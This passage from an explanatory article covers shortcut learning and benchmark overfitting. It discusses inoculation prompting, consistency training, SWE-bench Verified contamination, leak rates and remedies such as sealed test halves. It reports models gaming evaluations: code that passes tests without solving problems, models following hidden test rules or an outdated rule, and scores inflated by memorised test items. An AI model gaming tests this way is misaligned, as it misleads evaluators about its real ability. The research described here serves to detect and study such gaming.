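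Their other measurements show why a good score can be misleading. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still detect the artificial scanner pattern in 80% of retinal scans, using only the features meant to encode the disease. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 55%, close to chance. Rebalancing had evidently made the network rely less on the pattern without removing it from the features, much as last-layer retraining does. A model that reused those features for another task could therefore still use the shortcut.

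The benchmark did not include group DRO or IRM, and every network had to compress each image into four numbers. Every method was also given the spurious feature in advance. The methods helped less when the spurious feature was less closely tied to the label. On handwritten digits whose spurious feature was line thickness, no method helped much until the tie was stronger than 85%.

### What the methods cost

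Most of these methods lower average accuracy on data like the training set, because the shortcut helps there. Group DRO lowered it from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. Last-layer retraining lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

In 1,000 photographs with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training data, about 12 show a waterbird on land. Group DRO would get roughly three more of those right than standard training, but it would make about 35 more mistakes overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the team will use the classifier and how serious a mistake on the rare group is.

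The loss isn't inevitable. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing raised AUC from 79 to 88 even on the original test set, where sex is a much weaker predictor of the disease than it was in the training data.

The methods can also suppress core features. *DivIL* (2025) calls this over-invariance and reports it in several classic methods that look for stable features. When there are few environments and the penalty is strong, training can discard useful details of the core features along with the spurious ones. Suppose one country's cameras are blurrier, so that the bird's shape is right 92% of the time in one country and 86% in the other. Under IRM's formula, the total squared slope for shape is 0.0079, more than twice the 0.0032 for a background that matches 95% and 92% of the time. The penalty would therefore push the classifier away from the bird's shape and towards the background.

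*DivIL* adds a second training objective that needs no labels. It trains the network to match two altered versions of the same input and distinguish them from other inputs, which helps retain details that the penalty would remove. The method also hides random parts of the features during training. This can preserve more of the core features, but it could also preserve spurious details, so a team would still need a test on which the suspected shortcut fails.

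A network trained to discount one shortcut may still learn another. Müller and Berens cite research on COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive scans came from one source and the negative scans came from other hospitals. Markers, annotations and image borders all revealed the source, so balancing the data for one of them would have left the others as shortcuts.

### Language models and planted shortcuts

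When developers fine-tune a general language model on a narrow dataset, it can learn the dataset's shortcuts as its normal behaviour. Inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues introduced in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tries to prevent this by instructing the model to use the shortcut during training. Suppose every restaurant review in the training data that mentions the ambiance has a high rating. The developers add an instruction to each training prompt telling the model to rate such reviews highly, and leave that instruction out when they use the model.

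A plausible explanation is that training changes a model in proportion to how far its predictions are from the labels. If a model gives a high rating a probability of 50%, a training example with that rating pushes the probability up with a strength of 0.5 (one minus the probability). If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05. Training should therefore have less effect on what the model does without the instruction.

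Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings, including reviews with a planted correlation and code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. It reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also prevented it better afterwards, so developers can compare instructions before training. But somebody has to know the shortcut well enough to describe it, as with group labels.

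Consistency training needs no such description. It trains a model to give consistent answers. For example, the model may generate several answers to each question and then be trained on the one it is most confident in. Africa and Mani tested seven versions of the method in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). To plant a correlation, they fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no other review did. They then applied consistency training and measured how often the models still followed the correlation on 4,279 reviews that contradicted it.

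Reliance on the shortcut fell in about half of the 173 runs. This is not surprising, since answers that all follow the same shortcut also agree with one another.

Two of the seven versions train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. The version that compares the model's outputs with and without the cue reduced reliance on the shortcut in 14 of 20 runs, by 13 points on average. The version that compares its internal activity reduced reliance in only 6 of 20 runs and increased it by 9.5 points on average. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. Across all the experiments, models trained with these two versions averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other versions scored about 52%. Some of the apparent improvement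 may therefore come from models that had stopped following any rule, including the right one.

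## Keeping a benchmark from being overfitted

Researchers compared most of the training methods above on the same few test sets, mainly Waterbirds and CelebA. The best published score therefore partly reflects luck on those images. For large language models, the training data may also include the test questions.

A benchmark score can rise without a matching gain on fresh examples in three ways:

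| Cause | What the developers use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated use of one test set | Scores on the test | Testing 30 versions of a model and reporting the best score |
| Targeted optimisation | Knowledge of the test's style | Training on thousands of practice questions in the test's format |
| Contamination | The test examples themselves | Training on a web page that lists the questions and answers |

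The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose a team tests k equally good models and reports the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the models' true accuracy by at most about

standard error × √(2 ln k)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), as for the rare groups earlier. For models with a true accuracy of 90%, this gives:

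| Test examples | Standard error | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 7.8 points | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |

The size of the test matters much more than the number of models tried on it. Even picking the best of 1,000 models would raise the score by only about 1.1 points on a test with 10,000 examples.

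The formula holds only if nobody uses earlier scores to build the next model. If they do, the inflation can be far larger. Suppose a team submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 51.6%. But the team can then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50%, so that the sets match the correct answers about 50.4% of the time on average. A majority vote of these sets on each question scores about 60% on the test, but would still score about 50% on new questions.

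### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. To find out how much of the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection of both test sets. They took new images from the same sources, gave labellers the same instructions, and ended up with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. These are some of the scores:

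| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model on the original test | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model was less accurate on the new test images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Either the models had adapted to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

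Comparing scores across a long series of models can separate these explanations in a way that one model's score can't. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the latest models would have benefited most, and their lead would have shrunk on the new images. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

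The slope of 1.7 is less impressive than it looks because models close to 100% on the old test have little room left there, so differences between them look larger on any harder test. The probit scale corrects for this, and on it the first and last models for each benchmark in the table give a slope close to 1. That is still evidence against overfitting, since later gains carried over in full, even though they did not grow.

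There is also direct evidence that the new ImageNet images were harder. Online workers picked out the images that showed a given class, and the researchers recorded what share of the workers picked each image. Models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test when the researchers matched these shares to those of the original images, but 2.1 points higher when they used the images that workers picked most often.

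Even the matched images were harder than intended. With only about ten workers per image, the shares were noisy, and a poor image could reach a high share by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the shares again and corrected for this bias in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. The correction left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

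Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could have raised every model's score equally, leaving the ranking and the slope unchanged. The 3.6 points suggest that any such effect on ImageNet was small.

The researchers offer two possible explanations for why ten years of reuse did so little harm. The field may have followed something like the Ladder, an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that releases a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. Or standard training may produce fairly similar models, so few would score well by luck. Their data don't support one explanation over the other.

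### Tuning directly on the test set

A direct experiment from October 2026 measured what happens when researchers openly break the rule. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, repeated these steps 30 times for each of eight network designs on five benchmarks:

1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate.
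3. Pick one model by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy, and compare their scores on the test.

This took 36,000 trained models. The last two columns count how many of the eight designs overtook a rival because of the tuning.

| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test (points) | Only one design tuned on the test | All designs tuned on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
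| MNIST-1D, digits as one-dimensional signals | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| RTE, entailment | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The gains were largest on RTE, which has 2,767 examples in all, and smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000. In 35 of the 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The two ways of choosing gave about the same accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images from Recht and colleagues, as one would expect if the gain was luck.

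When every design was tuned on the test, the winner on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same. When only one design at a time was tuned this way, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival that they had trailed. Tuning on the test therefore does little harm to a ranking if everyone does it, but it is unfair if only some do. Some well-known code already does it. The settings for BERT and RoBERTa, for example, were chosen on the same public part of a language benchmark that was used to report their results.

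The experiment covers only a random search of 30 settings. A search that learns from earlier scores could inflate results more, as the majority vote shows. The result also doesn't extend to out-of-distribution tests. On DomainBed's coloured digits, using labelled examples from the new source to choose the settings changed how the methods ranked.

### The coding benchmark that OpenAI dropped

Repeated use reveals only a few scores to developers, but contamination can reveal the answers. A well-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives the description of a real bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers had removed faulty tasks from an earlier one. Most developers of leading models came to report scores on it.

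In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for dropping it. The first was faulty tests. Engineers checked 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned.
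- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose difficult tasks for this check, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If nobody could solve those from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

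The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not how often this happened, so the results don't show which model had the largest advantage.

The two faults make each other worse. A competent programmer can solve a well-described task without having seen it, but passing a test with an unstated requirement takes luck or memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't in the description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. As scores approach the maximum, a larger share of each gain is likely to come from such tasks.

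OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its search found fewer and milder signs of contamination. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. The graders check what the program does instead of how its code looks.

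New tasks reduce contamination, but a small test is easier to overfit through repeated use. With 113 tasks and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the best of 30 equally good models could score nearly ten points above its true accuracy by luck.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

A model can also do well on a new benchmark because its developers trained it on very similar tasks. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), checks for this by changing the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updating the tests to match. One change requires lowercase file names.

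In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported a rerun of this comparison with two Chinese models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The researchers suggest that the models had overfitted to specific benchmarks. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the drops alone how much comes from unfamiliarity and how much from harder tasks, since an added requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong. The human check that researchers used for contrast sets would help separate the two, as would testing a model that finished training before DeepSWE existed. The difference between the two drops is also too small to rank the models on 89 tasks.

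The same researchers looked for more specific signs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks. They used an automatic judge to check whether the models stated rules that appear in the hidden tests but not in the instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

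The model may have guessed some of these rules. In one task, it had to harmonise a melody for four voices, and it listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test used. But choirs have conventional ranges, which a model could have learned from any textbook. An experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) is harder to explain as guessing. They edited tasks to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

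### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* contains much stronger evidence about base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer to see whether it would produce other questions from the same test.

Under their strict matching rule, a test example counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one piece. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases and different programs that solved the same problem didn't count. The question in the prompt and the solved examples didn't count either.

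The table shows the leak rates on six of the 20 benchmarks. The last two rows give each model's average score on all 20, first scored as usual and then with every leaked example marked wrong.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
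| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked examples marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first place to last. The test questions were almost certainly in its training data. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including a misspelling of "example" from the original.

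The adjusted score is a poor measure of ability, though. It gives no credit for a leaked question even if the model could have solved it unaided, so a model with a leak rate of 96% can't score above 4%. For three benchmarks, the published figures are enough to work out how ERNIE did on the questions that did not leak:

| Benchmark | All questions | Leaked ones marked wrong | Only those that did not leak |
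|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six problems) |

ERNIE did almost as well on these questions as on the whole test. It may be able to do most of the tasks without having seen them, or it may also have trained on the remaining questions but be unable to recite them word for word. On GSM8K it did about six points better on leaked questions than on the others, which is some evidence that memory helped. The adjusted score measures how much of a result comes from leaked examples, but ERNIE's fall to last place doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four.

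Low leak rates are also weak evidence. ERNIE's rate on HumanEval+ is only 6.1%, although that benchmark uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests and different reference solutions.

New questions can separate ability from memorization more directly. In an early example, GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write new arithmetic problems to match those in GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well as on GSM8K.

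Altered questions can show whether a model has memorised a benchmark. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The models scored close to zero with up to ten copies, but nearly the maximum with about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had only memorised the solutions.

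The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is very small by current standards, and none could do the mathematics without the leak. The experiment therefore shows that altered questions expose pure memorisation, but it can't show whether a more capable model would also learn some mathematics from leaked solutions.

Contamination detectors look for statistical signs that a model has seen a text before, so they don't require new test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that most existing detectors did little better than chance on contaminated reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If such a detector finds no contamination, that is therefore very weak evidence that there is none. Word-for-word recitation is convincing evidence of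 contamination, but its absence doesn't rule contamination out.

### When removing duplicates changes nothing

If a team has access to the training data, it can look for test examples there and delete them. An audit of brain scans shows why that may not be enough. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined public collections on which many papers report over 98% accuracy at recognising tumours. They found three problems in the most widely used one:

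- **Duplicates.** Of the 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training set.
- **Shared patients.** The researchers could trace 201 test images to their original source. For 192 of them, the training set had another image of the same patient.
- **Different sources for different labels.** The scans without tumours came from another collection than most of the scans with tumours.

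They trained nine kinds of network and tested each with and without the 460 duplicates. Deleting the duplicates barely changed the scores. Balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes, rose by 0.9 points on average, and the best network scored 95.0% both times. Someone who checked only for duplicates could easily have concluded that the benchmark was sound.

The third problem is the same kind of shortcut as the hospital marks in merged X-ray collections. To measure its strength, the researchers trained a simple classifier on properties of the image files, such as their size and compression settings, without the image content. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. Among the networks that used the image content, the best reached 98.9% and a standard ResNet-50 reached 96.7%.

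This shows that a network could score in the high nineties without recognising tumours, as long as it could detect traces of the source in the pixels. It doesn't prove that these networks relied on the source, because they never saw the file properties. They lost only three points on average when tested on 559 images from a second collection, but that collection was also one of the sources of the first, so the same traces may have helped.

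A common way to detect duplicate images is to compare their rough outlines. In a collection of chest X-rays with no duplicates, this method wrongly flagged 93% of the test images because scans of the same body part look alike. Vangala and colleagues used a stricter pixel comparison, which flagged none of them.

### Private tests and dated questions

Keeping the test questions secret is the obvious defence against contamination. It does less against the other two causes, since developers can still choose models by their scores on a private test and train them on similar questions if they know the test's style. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified, and it is incomplete when a company runs its own model on a private test, because the company receives the questions.

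In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined whether keeping a benchmark private keeps it useful for longer. They studied saturation, which occurs when the best models score so similarly that their scores no longer show which is better. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. The researchers conclude that test makers should not rely on secrecy alone.

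The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy cut the saturation rate from 50% to 20%, a sample of four would usually fail to show it. Saturation also isn't the same as overfitting, since the best models may score alike because they have all mastered the task.

Their measure of saturation affects the results as well:

index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

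A benchmark with an index of 0.7 or more counts as highly saturated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions, treating those as 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an index of about 0.8. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.44 points and the two models would be easy to tell apart. For the same gap between scores, the formula still gives larger tests a lower index, so the researchers' finding that larger tests saturate less partly results from the formula itself.

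Another defence is to record when each question first appeared and score a model only on questions newer than its training data. A sudden drop in accuracy on questions from after the training cutoff suggests that the older ones had leaked. But newer questions may also be harder, and fewer of the existing questions are recent enough to use with each new model. Repackaging old questions doesn't make them new, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from existing ones.

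### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Repeated use | Targeted optimisation | Contamination | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same source | Exposes it | Misses it if the style is the same | Exposes it | The new questions may be harder |
| Altered questions | Exposes some of it | Exposes some of it | Exposes memorised answers | The changes may add difficulty |
| Private test | Helps only if the number of tries is limited | Little help | Prevents it while the test stays secret | Outsiders can't find errors |
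| Dated questions | Helps as new questions arrive | Little help | Prevents it for recent questions | Difficulty may change over time |
| Removing duplicates | No help | No help | Removes the copies it finds | Leaves shared patients and sources |
| Contamination detectors | No help | No help | Useful mainly when they find something | Unreliable on reasoning models |

No single remedy deals with all three causes. New and altered questions are the most informative, because they measure the loss directly instead of looking for traces of its cause. For a team that builds its own benchmark, the evidence suggests the following steps:

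1. **Seal half of the test.** Collect twice as many examples as necessary, divide them at random and keep one half secret. A year or two later, run the leading models on both halves. The two halves are equally hard apart from chance, which avoids the main difficulty with the new ImageNet test. With 5,000 examples in each half and 90% accuracy, the difference has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a gap of more than about 1.2 points would be a sign of overfitting. Recht and colleagues knew of no such sealed half for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.
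2. **Count the tries.** Choose settings on validation data and record how often anyone runs the test. The formula for the best of k models then shows how much of a lead could be luck. If somebody did tune on the test, the report should say so.
3. **Alter a sample of the questions.** Change the numbers, the wording or one requirement, and have people answer both versions to measure any added difficulty.
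4. **Keep the answers out of training data.** OpenAI advises putting public test files behind a password. Test makers can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and filter them out.
5. **Train a classifier that shouldn't work.** Give it only the file properties of a scan, for example, or only the hypothesis of an inference pair. Vangala and colleagues put this check ahead of removing duplicates, and it takes minutes.
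6. **Publish the checks with the scores.** Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard needs an audit trail. It would include the results of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.
7. **Decide in advance when to replace the test.** Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting rules for revising or retiring a benchmark once the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. At that point, a team can add harder questions or more of them, depending on whether the models have reached the ceiling or the test is too small to separate them.
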